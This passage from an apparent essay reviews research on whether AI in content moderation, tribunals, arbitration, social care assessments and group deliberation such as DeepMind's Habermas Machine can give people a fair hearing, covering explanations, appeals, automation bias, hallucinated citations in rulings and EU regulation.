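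In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert compared Reddit users who had received an explanation for a removal with users who had not. Those who received one were less likely to have later posts removed. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) draws on this work to suggest that more explanation could improve users' sense of fairness and reduce moderators' workload. However, moderators choose when to explain, and they may explain more often to newcomers who made an honest mistake. Those users would be less likely to break the rules again even without an explanation.

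In *Social Media Governance* (2021), Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues found that Facebook users who thought the platform had treated them fairly when it removed a post were less likely to break the rules later. Unlike Tyler's Chicago interviews, which relied on self-reports, the study used the platform's records of what users did, but its evidence is still correlational.

The largest recent study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results for explanations. It analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, using the messages that told users why a post had been removed. It estimated how likely each user was to withdraw, by posting far less afterwards, or to resist, by having an unusually high share of later posts removed. Users who did neither were counted as complying. For example, a user with a 20% chance of having withdrawn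 and a 10% chance of resisting had a 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, chance of complying.

Users complied most, and withdrew least, when the message came from a bot. They withdrew most when it came from an anonymous account shared by the moderators. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance in routine cases, but could increase it for serious violations. A user who has posted something harmful may read a long explanation as a lecture or an invitation to argue.

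The finding about bots fits poorly with the relational account, which suggests that people would respond better to a human moderator. But bots may handle the simplest violations, such as a missing tag in a title, which users can easily correct and have little reason to resent. Zhou and colleagues also identified bots by their usernames, so they may have misclassified some accounts. And they counted users as compliant if they kept posting without getting into much more trouble, so even compliant users may have thought the removal outrageous.

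There is less evidence about appeals against removals, and it is discouraging. Yurrita and colleagues report that Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs and none made people think the decision was fairer. A right of appeal did improve procedural ratings in Kim's experiment, but the experiment compared it with a rule that explicitly prohibited appeals, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

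### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The European Union requires platforms to give reasons and allow appeals. Under Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, a company that removes or restricts a post must generally send the author a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the company relied on, the law or rule it applied and, where relevant, its use of automated tools. It must also explain how to seek redress. The Act requires this decision explanation to be specific enough to help the author challenge the decision.

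Article 20 gives an author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it must send the author a reasoned decision either way. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and software alone may not decide a complaint. Small companies are generally exempt. Under Article 21, an author who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company, but its ruling does not bind the platform.

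The Act comes closest to requiring responsive reasons at the complaint stage, because by then the post's author has said something for the platform to answer. But the platform hears her only after removing the post, when a comment on yesterday's news may have lost its audience. A standard reply that repeats the rule would also give her little sign that anyone had considered her argument.

Platforms have to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but these numbers don't give the error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, receives 50,000 complaints and restores 15,000 posts. It has reversed 30% of the decisions that users challenged but only 1.5% of all its removals. Its error rate is likely to be below 30%, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to complain, and above 1.5%, because many people with a good case never do.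 A fall in reversals could mean that the software has improved, or that reviewers have become less willing to overrule it. To find out which, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of removals, including those that nobody challenged.

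## Can a machine treat people with respect?

A refusal can be rude even when it comes with good reasons and a right of appeal. A language model can always be polite, for example by using a claimant's name, thanking her for her evidence and acknowledging that the process has been hard on her. Whether this politeness amounts to respect depends on why respect matters to her.

On the relational account, it matters because an authority's treatment of people tells them how they stand in the group it represents. This suggests an argument against machines:

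1. A courteous hearing reassures a claimant because it is evidence of how her community regards her.
2. Only someone who acts for the community can give her this evidence.
3. The official must also be able to withhold the courtesy. If he would have been just as polite whatever he thought of her, his politeness reveals nothing.
4. A program does not belong to the community and has no opinion of her, and its developers have set it to be polite to everyone.
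5. Its politeness therefore tells her nothing about her standing.

An official's politeness is evidence of respect because the official could have been rude. In an invented example, a claimant thinks there is a 50% chance that the benefits office respects people like her. Officials are polite 90% of the time in a respectful office and 40% of the time in a disrespectful one. After one polite interview, she should raise her estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20), or 69%. If a program that is always polite interviews her instead, and both kinds of office would install it, her estimate should stay at 50%.

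By the same reasoning, bad treatment from a machine should hurt less than bad treatment from a person. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged coercive computers less unjust than coercive humans.

### Whose respect is it?

The calculation assumes that both kinds of office would buy the same program. If only a respectful office would pay for a program that asks follow-up questions and lets the claimant correct its summary, the program is evidence of the office's attitude towards claimants in general, though not towards her in particular. That may be enough, since a public body owes all claimants the same respect. The drawback of this defence is that the office's decision not to send an official would then also express its attitude.

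Machines should also be compared with how officials actually behave. In the usual Queensland breath test, the officer barely spoke to the driver. Officials who can withhold respect will sometimes do so, perhaps more often from some groups than from others. If a program were polite to everyone, people whom officials usually treat well would lose a reassurance, but others would be spared some contempt.

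Another reply is that people do not reason about machines in this way. Research on human–computer interaction has long found that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers without thinking about it. If a courteous program sets off the same automatic response as a courteous clerk, its lack of an opinion may make little difference at the time.

Lau and colleagues tested how people respond when a lifelike machine rejects them. In July 2025, 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States had a short video interview for an imaginary customer support job. The interviewer was a photorealistic avatar running on a small OpenAI model. It greeted them by name, acknowledged what they said and asked for clarification. The same avatar then delivered a polite rejection, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The avatars were Black or white and male or female, so they matched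 each participant in race, sex, both or neither.

Matching participants and avatars by race and sex did not affect how much participants trusted the interviewer. But participants whose avatar was of another race agreed more that their ethnicity had affected their treatment (2.19 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 1.82). Those who shared only race or only sex with the avatar rated the result about 0.3 points less fair than those who shared both or neither. The researchers also measured procedural justice but report no effect of matching on it.

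People evidently react to an avatar as a social being, and they may suspect it of prejudice or credit it with good manners. Its manners can also mislead them. One participant was surprised by the rejection because the avatar had said the answers were good. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it cannot show whether courtesy from a person would have mattered more.

*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) comes closer to varying politeness itself. Disrespectful wording often led participants to reject objectively fair proposals. However, the participants were language models, so the result is not evidence about how people would react.

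### Feeling heard by a machine

*Feeling heard*, a paper that combines research on voice, relationships and healthcare, defines the feeling as having a voice and a listener who seems attentive, empathetic and respectful. This is close to what people want from a hearing, according to the relational account. Several experiments have measured whether AI can provide it.

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an experiment in which people described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply written either by Microsoft's Bing Chat or by an untrained person. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label, the researchers told some participants that an AI reply came from a human, and some that a human reply came from an AI.

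Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But believing that a reply came from AI made people feel less heard. According to USC (2024), the three researchers' university, the two effects were about the same size and essentially cancelled out. The belief had less effect on people with a favourable view of AI. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI kept to emotional support, while humans offered too many practical suggestions.

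Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) later repeated the label effect on a larger scale in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with over 6,000 participants. People rated the same AI-written messages as more empathetic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The effect held across several language models and across replies of different lengths and delays. It came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care, which are the hardest to believe from a machine.

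People may now feel more heard by an AI than by a human even when they know which one is replying. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a human or ChatGPT would reply to them, knowing that the replies would be labelled accurately. They imagined themselves in written situations in three of the studies and described their own in the fourth. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but ChatGPT's replies made them feel more heard. The difference was 0.84 points out of 7 when student research assistants wrote the human replies, 0.21 when crisis responders and others selected for their quality wrote them, and 0.26 when participants described their own situations.

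Participants rated ChatGPT only when they had chosen it, so they may have picked it for situations where its replies would suit them. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found a similar advantage for AI among observers who did not choose the source, even when the researchers told them what it was.

Wenger and colleagues also asked how much effort had gone into each reply, which bears on the idea that respect means something because the giver takes trouble over it. People felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human authors. This supports the relational account, but participants also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, although a chatbot produces a long, careful reply in seconds. They may have judged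 effort by the text alone, as a claimant might with an official letter.

That impression may not last. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that the replies follow templates. Someone who renews a claim every few months might notice the repetition, though someone who writes to an office only once would not.

All these studies concern comfort from a listener with no power over the speaker. Someone whose benefits depend on a tribunal's decision wants the tribunal to address her arguments as well as acknowledge her feelings. Avoiding practical matters therefore makes a ruling worse, even though it improves a consoling message.

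Giving AI power over people may also reverse a benefit that *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports from three of its six studies. After a minor upset, such as a rude remark, people who received support from AI were less afraid that the supporter would think badly of them, and this improved their well-being. Raveendhran and Foulk attribute this to people not expecting AI to have social motives. A machine's lack of an opinion makes its courtesy uninformative, but it also makes the machine easier to confide in. A claimant describing incontinence or debt might therefore prefer a machine, but she would still know that it could refuse her claim.

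### Reducing a person to numbers

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied decisions about people's jobs. They suspected that people see algorithms as reductionistic, believing that they turn qualities such as leadership into numbers, or leave them out, and then fail to consider the facts in context. All five of their studies compared algorithms with human decision-makers, using fairness ratings from 1 to 7. The table gives the results of three.

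| Decision | Participants | Algorithm | Humans | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting or laying off half a company's staff | 199 online workers | 4.21 | 4.92 | 0.50 |
| Pay, promotion and layoffs at a university | 1,654 of its employees | 3.35 | 3.52 | 0.11 |
| Annual performance reviews | 197 students | 3.87 | 4.35 | 0.39 |

In the first study, participants thought that the algorithm considered more factors than managers did (7.5 against 6.0 on average), but gave less weight to qualities such as attitude and potential. They therefore objected to the kind of information it used rather than the amount. Half of the descriptions given to the university employees said that the process considered leadership, attitudes and potential for growth. This statement raised ratings for both the algorithm and the human team, but did not significantly narrow the gap between them.

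The performance reviews are the most relevant to voice because employees could explain themselves in both versions. They recorded a video about their achievements and difficulties, and the algorithm or manager evaluated it along with their sales figures. Participants still agreed more strongly about the algorithm than the manager that it would reduce them to a number and lose information about them (*d* = 0.75).

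In another study, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to job opportunities. Some learned in detail what the evaluator would look for, such as insightful ideas, posture and tone of voice. These details made a human evaluator seem fairer (*d* = 0.46) but did not make an algorithm seem fairer. The choice of details may partly explain this, because software that scores people's facial expressions is more unsettling than an interviewer who notices them.

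Newman and colleagues explain their results by accuracy and leave respect to future research, though they say that ignoring the context of someone's work would probably feel disrespectful. One pattern in their data fits the relational account poorly. People should learn more about their standing from how their own group treats them, yet the gap was smallest among employees judging a process for their own kind of workplace. This is weak evidence, because the studies differed in other ways and only about 16% of the invited employees took part. The participants were also judging algorithms as people imagined them in 2020. A language model can discuss why someone's sales fell while her mother was dying, and these studies don't show whether that would satisfy the participants.

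### Having a view of one's own

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases respect on considering a person's own view of her case, not on what her treatment tells her about her standing. *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) contrasts applying a law to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. An inspector can deal with a house correctly just by examining it, but a person has her own view of what she did and how the law applies to it. A court that ignored this view would treat her like the house, even if its ruling was right, and so would a system that scored a claimant from her records without asking her anything.

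Lon Fuller's condition is that the decision must respond to the proofs and arguments that the parties present, because otherwise presenting them has no point. If the judge decides on a ground wholly outside them, Fuller thinks the process becomes a sham. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) contrasts this way of taking part in a decision with voting in an election or negotiating a contract.

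A system that responds to arguments could meet Fuller's condition, and researchers can test whether it does. They could run the same 1,000 benefit appeals with no letter from a relative, with a relevant letter, and with an irrelevant letter of the same length. If the relevant letter changed the result in 12% of appeals and the irrelevant one in 1%, the system would be responding to content. If the figures were 12% and 11%, it would mostly be responding to length. Researchers can't rerun a human judge this way. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested would have failed a similar test, because the position of the right answer in earlier examples influenced them, and no litigant would think to argue about that position.

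Waldron's condition is harder to apply. If respect is a feature of the procedure, an institution could show it through software that collects the claimant's view, addresses it and lets it change the result, but if respect is one person's recognition of another, software cannot show it unless it too has a point of view. Waldron's contrast is about the person being judged, not the judge, which favours the procedural reading, but his list of what a proper hearing requires includes a legally trained, independent judge. Someone who accepts the procedural reading could still object to most current uses of AI, since a tool that summarises an interview without letting the applicant correct the summary does not address her view.

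### The cost of telling people

If people feel more heard when they think the listener is human, an institution that discloses its use of AI loses some goodwill. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) measured this loss in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They labelled advice as coming from a human, from AI or from a human with AI, and about 350 people rated each version. The AI label lowered ratings of empathy by a *d* of 0.27, about the size of the fairness gap in the AI judge experiments. The human-with-AI label did no better than the AI label.

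How much an honest AI label seems to reduce people's sense of being heard depends on the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers that match the pattern Yin and colleagues found, that an AI's better wording adds 0.3 points to how heard people feel and that the AI label removes 0.3. If an honestly labelled human reply scores 5.0, an honestly labelled AI reply also scores 5.0, and an AI reply that people believe is human scores 5.3. The honest AI reply therefore scores 0.3 points lower than the deceptive one but the same as the human reply.

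Concealing the use of AI can also do harm, including to human officials. In the research by Rubin and colleagues, participants who suspected that AI had helped to write messages labelled as human found those messages less empathetic and supportive. If people learn that tribunals and benefits offices use AI without telling them, they may doubt even the considerate letters that officials wrote themselves.

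## Does it matter that a human decides and AI only assists?

Courts and public bodies that use AI usually promise that a human still makes the decision. In *Evans*, the tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Copilot. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he thought this disclosure was appropriate, although he had no general duty to make it. He wrote that the decision "has my name at the end" and that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself.

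Telling a litigant that a human decides and AI only assists establishes who is responsible for the decision. But she also wants that person to take in what she said, and a judge can accept full responsibility for a ruling without having read her evidence.

### AI summaries in tribunals

Joe Tomlinson and colleagues' vignette experiment on AI summaries of the bundle, the set of documents in a benefit appeal, was one of two in *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins* (2025). In the other, the AI recorded and summarised the hearing. Participants in both only read about a tribunal. Sargeant gives these results:

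| Participants who agreed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| *AI summarises the bundle (1,186 participants)* | | |
| The process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| The judge could make an informed decision (strong agreement only) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| *AI summarises the hearing (1,242 participants)* | | |
| The process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| The judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

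Without AI, 57.9% of participants in one experiment agreed that the process was fair, compared with 23.3% in the other. The second figure may count only strong agreement, so effect sizes are safer to compare than percentage differences. If opinions follow a bell curve, having AI summarise the bundle lowered fairness ratings by a *d* of about 1.0, and having it summarise the hearing lowered them by about 0.35.

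The first effect is about three times the gap between human and AI judges in Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments. It is more likely that the two sets of participants had different comparisons in mind than that people mind an AI summary more than an AI judge. Chen and colleagues described both judges as highly competent. Tomlinson's participants could compare a judge who reads the documents with one who perhaps does not, and many called the tools shortcuts unsuited to a judge's role. Some also saw the tools as a threat to voice and dignity, or suspected that the government could use them to manipulate decisions.

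A Kenyan experiment that Sargeant describes supports this explanation. Brian Flanagan and colleagues (2025) told 2,246 people about a judge whose decision drew on legal analysis by a human or AI law clerk. The type of clerk made no significant difference to how legitimate people thought the decision was. The judge relied on someone else's work in both versions, so the experiment separated the effect of AI from that of delegation. In an American survey of 1,800 people by Anna Fine and colleagues (2025), participants thought best of a judge who used no AI, and their ratings fell most sharply when the judge relied on it entirely. People in the two countries may also differ in how much they trust judges or AI.

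### Checked and unchecked notes

If people mainly object to a decision-maker who skips the evidence, they should object less when a person checks the AI's work. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in social care, where dozens of English councils are trying out AI note-taking. The study analysed answers from 1,102 of the 1,127 carers it recruited in England. About half looked after someone whose care needs a council had assessed, and a tenth had been assessed themselves.

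The carers read about Alex, who has mobility problems. A social worker visits Alex at home and asks questions for about an hour, and at one point Alex becomes tearful. In the first version, the social worker types notes and reviews them afterwards. In the second, AI software summarises a recording and the social worker checks and corrects the summary. In the third, she uses the summary without checking it. The social worker makes the decision in every version. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5 for six of the nine statements.

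| Statement about the process | Typed notes | Checked AI summary | Unchecked AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex could express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| The social worker had enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Alex had sufficient control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| It was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| It treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
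| It respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

Alex spoke to the same person for the same hour in all three versions, but carers thought Alex was less able to express views when nobody checked the summary. They apparently cared both about Alex's chance to speak and about how much of what Alex said would reach the decision.

Checked summaries did about as well as typed notes on the first four statements and on two others, about understanding Alex's situation and being impartial. They did worse on privacy and on treating Alex as a person (*d* = 0.29). Checking the summaries therefore seems to restore most of the value of voice, but not all of the respect. This fits the relational account, although the worse result on privacy may only reflect dislike of the recording.

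The third version has a weakness as a test of AI, because it describes a social worker who fails to check her facts. Carers might have been just as critical if she had typed her own notes and not checked them. The experiment had no such version, so it cannot separate distrust of AI from disapproval of carelessness.

A judge's review may not have to be thorough to reassure people. In the 2026 experiments on hybrid courts, where a judge reviews an algorithm's recommendation, Chen and colleagues made this review either thorough or brief. The hybrid court closed the fairness gap even when the judge did very little. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

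The carers' strong reaction to unchecked notes is consistent with this, since even a brief review is still a review. However, the carers learned from the story that nobody had checked the notes, whereas a real claimant seldom learns whether an official spent an hour or a minute on her summary. An institution that reduces its checks to a formality may therefore lose little public approval.

### What a summary does to voice

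Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output even when better evidence is available. In a laboratory study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

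Judges do not always defer in this way. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) studied a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding whether to release arrested people received an algorithm's risk assessment in only some cases. The assessments had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

The result is reassuring about recommendations but less so about summaries. A judge can disagree with a risk score because she has formed her own view from the case papers. If she starts with a summary, she bases her view on it and has trouble objecting to what it leaves out.

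Suppose a tool summarises 1,000 case files, making a false statement in 30 summaries and omitting an important fact from 60 others. A judge who looks up every statement in the summaries will find all 30 false ones but none of the 60 omissions. To find those, she must read the full files, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Alex's social worker was in a better position because she had attended the meeting and could compare the summary with her memory.

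A judge who reads the file first and later uses the summary to find things again has the same advantage. The English judicial guidance requires judges to read the underlying documents, but they can still be tempted to start with the summary, and more so as their workload grows. Eastern Eye reports a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year earlier. The Administrative Justice Council, which advises on the tribunal system, has encouraged the careful development of tools to summarise documents, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AJC publishes final report on digitisation and the user experience*.

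Some assistance also goes beyond condensing documents. The training materials for immigration judges show how AI can list the disputed issues and put the list into a template for the decision. These judges are not allowed to use AI for analysis, but identifying the issues is part of analysing a case. If an appellant argues that the police in her country would not protect her, and the list mentions only whether her account is credible, the judge may write a careful decision that never addresses her argument about the police.

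A summarising tool can also affect the two sides unequally. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, worry that an AI clerk could introduce ideological bias without the judge noticing, and that parties could manipulate it. A lawyer who knew what the tool tends to pick out could write for it as well as for the judge, while an appellant without a lawyer would not know to do so. The paper's experiments test whether making a model reason from established legal doctrine limits these problems, because in their view the human judge "can only do so much".

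Little is known about how well human oversight works in practice. Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in use or development in the UK justice system and found public evaluations of only seven. None of the evaluations of tools in use examined whether human oversight was effective. Researchers have also hardly studied what happens when several tools are used on one case. For example, when one tool transcribes a hearing and another summarises the transcript, mistakes in the transcript can carry over into the summary.

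### Whoever decides must hear

Under an old legal principle, a party's right to be heard is met only if the person who listens to her also decides the case. In 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec applied this principle to AI in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI. An award is the ruling of an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose and usually pay.

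The arbitrator had dismissed a claim by an association of residential care providers because he considered a contractual notice requirement valid. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* lists the authorities in his analysis: five that did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitration award) and a labour tribunal decision that did not support his point. According to extracts translated by Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, these were the only authorities he used to support his own reasoning. The court concluded that he had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result. It annulled his award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

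The judge did not hold that every ruling with an AI error must be overturned. The result might have been different if the arbitrator had made little use of AI or had used it only on a minor issue. An appeal court applying a different standard might also uphold a ruling that was otherwise reasonable.

The court inferred from the false citations that the arbitrator had used AI, but had no direct evidence of it. The citations are good evidence that he did not check his sources, but weaker evidence that he did not decide the case. He might have read the file, reached his own conclusion and asked a chatbot to find supporting cases. An arbitrator who let a model decide everything but checked its citations would leave no false citations.

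*FJL v TGO* (2026), a High Court of South Africa case between divorced parents, raised the same problem. The father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ruled that the children should stay while he pursued his appeal. Lawyers for both sides agreed that the judgment contained 11 errors in its references to other cases, including misattributed quotations and a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*.

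Two of the three judges who heard the father's challenge upheld the ruling and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If she had been able to conclude that a machine had really made the decision, she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute in a fair hearing. She reconsidered the question herself using genuine authorities.

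India's Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank* in July 2026, as Opperman recounts. It held that a decision based on even "an iota" of hallucinated material is no decision at all, whether or not the material affected the result. The rule gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it also means a sound ruling could be invalidated because of one false footnote.

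None of these rulings would help the woman whose judge relied on a summary that left out her sister's letter. The written decision might cite only real cases and state only true facts. She could complain that it failed to deal with her evidence, but she would not know that the summary had left the letter out.

Judges relied on assistants long before AI, and courts have had to decide how much help is too much. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an award in 1999 as a trainee lawyer for an arbitrator, who told him what to write and then edited the draft substantially. The losing company claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. It said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".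 This test applies equally well to software. Under it, an arbitrator may use an AI draft if the parties have agreed to one and he has thought the case through, but the parties can rarely find out whether he has.

### Reasons as evidence of a hearing

Courts normally have to give reasons for their judgments. Opperman quotes South Africa's Constitutional Court, which has said that reasons explain to the parties and the public why a case was decided as it was, and that giving them "curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". It can do this because a judge may notice, while writing, that she has no reasons for her decision.

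Even if a judge's written reasons discuss the sister's letter, they no longer show that the judge read it, because a language model could have written them.

The Quebec court quoted a scholar's argument that a judgment has authority only if the deciding court itself has produced an acceptable justification. On this view, a sound argument written by a model would be enough only if the judge had worked through it and adopted it as her own reasoning. The judgment would read the same either way, so the parties depend on the judge to disclose how she used AI, even though she may lose some goodwill by doing so.

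### Letting people correct the summary

As another safeguard, many of the carers in Meers and colleagues' study wanted the person being assessed to get a copy of the AI summary and a chance to correct it. Asylum applicants in Britain have no such chance, but the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private arbitrations, has built one into its AI arbitrator.

The service opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that turn on documents, without witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a case goes through these stages:

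1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries.
3. The AI produces a timeline and summaries of the case, including each side's position and the main issues. The parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator reviews its analysis.
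5. The AI drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises and issues.

The parties can therefore correct the AI's account of their case before anyone decides it. This gives them process control over the summary as well. If the tool missed a letter about delayed steel deliveries, for example, a lawyer could add it. Mayer Brown (2025) says the step responds to a familiar complaint that the judge or arbitrator did not properly understand a party's evidence or arguments. In ordinary arbitration, a party cannot inspect the arbitrator's understanding of her case before the award arrives.

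The parties do not see the fourth-stage analysis or the draft award. They can correct the AI's account of what they said, but cannot respond to its reasons for finding against them. The draft also matters more than any summary, because the human arbitrator starts from a complete answer. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes that arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any mistakes. It also reports that early tests produced results 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. Some of that saving presumably comes from the arbitrator doing less work. If arbitrators rarely changed the AI's conclusions, the parties might reasonably ask who had decided their case, although infrequent changes could also mean that the drafts were good.

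The chance to correct a summary also helps some people more than others. Construction companies have lawyers who can check it against their own submissions. A disabled claimant given six pages and a week to reply might miss the same omission that the judge missed, and her silence could then count as agreement that the summary was accurate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Systems intended for similar uses in arbitration and other forms of alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision.

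Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act names automation bias as something overseers must be able to guard against. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply to systems for courts from 2 December 2027.

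It is less clear whether a tool that only summarises case files counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform a preparatory task, if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider could argue that a summary is only preparation. The reply is that a judge who relies on a summary decides based on what it contains, so an omission can influence the outcome as much as a bad recommendation.

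Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers whether judges have the skills and motivation for the oversight that the Act requires, and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. One difficulty is that a judge sees only her own cases. If a tool left letters from relatives out of its summaries of 5% of files, a judge who decided 100 appeals a year would see about five of these summaries, and would have no reason to connect them even if she noticed every omission. A team that compared thousands of summaries with the original files could detect the pattern and have the tool corrected.

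## When AI combines many opinions, does each person's view affect the result?

When an AI system combines hundreds of opinions, a participant can rarely tell whether hers affected the result. Her concern may appear in the final statement because 30 other people also raised it. If it doesn't appear, the system may have ignored her, or it may have counted her concern and found that few people shared it.

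A view has influence if leaving it out would change the result or how likely that result is. People can't always tell whether their view had influence, and they may feel heard even when it had none. Questionnaires measure whether people feel heard, so to measure influence, someone has to examine how the system works and run it again with one view left out.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people who disagree can all endorse. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied it with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

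1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a shortlist.
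5. Participants rank the shortlisted statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, participants rank these, and everyone then chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

A participant can therefore affect the result through her opinion, her rankings and her critique.

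### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for popular statements, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The comparison covered only first statements, because the human mediators had no critique phase. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings of the two sets of statements did not differ significantly on including the minority's view or summarising the opinions fairly.

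In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a revision simply because they had put effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Participants ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher, which is good evidence that the critiques, taken together, changed the result.

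Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Agreement rose similarly in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population.

To estimate how much weight minorities' opinions had in the statements, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on this line and the minority's average 0.2. If a statement falls at 0.63, the minority's weight is about 0.29, because 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2 is about 0.63. In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their average weight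 in the first statements was 0.29. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36.

These averages are encouraging, but they show little about individuals. A weight of 0.29 could come from statements that ignored the minority in some groups and favoured it in others. The line also measures only how far a text is for or against something. If a woman opposes votes at 16 because of what she has seen as a teacher, the statement might move towards her side but leave out her reason.

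### Trust in the machine's objectivity

Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. After each discussion, they answered questions about how it had affected them:

| Answer | Share of discussions |
|---|---|
| My view moved closer to the group opinion | 30.1% |
| My view did not change | 60.3% |
| My view moved in some other way | 4.6% |
| The final group opinion best expresses my current view | 66.6% |
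| My own original opinion best expresses it | 33.3% |

These answers concern how the process changed the participants. They do not show how far each participant changed the statement.

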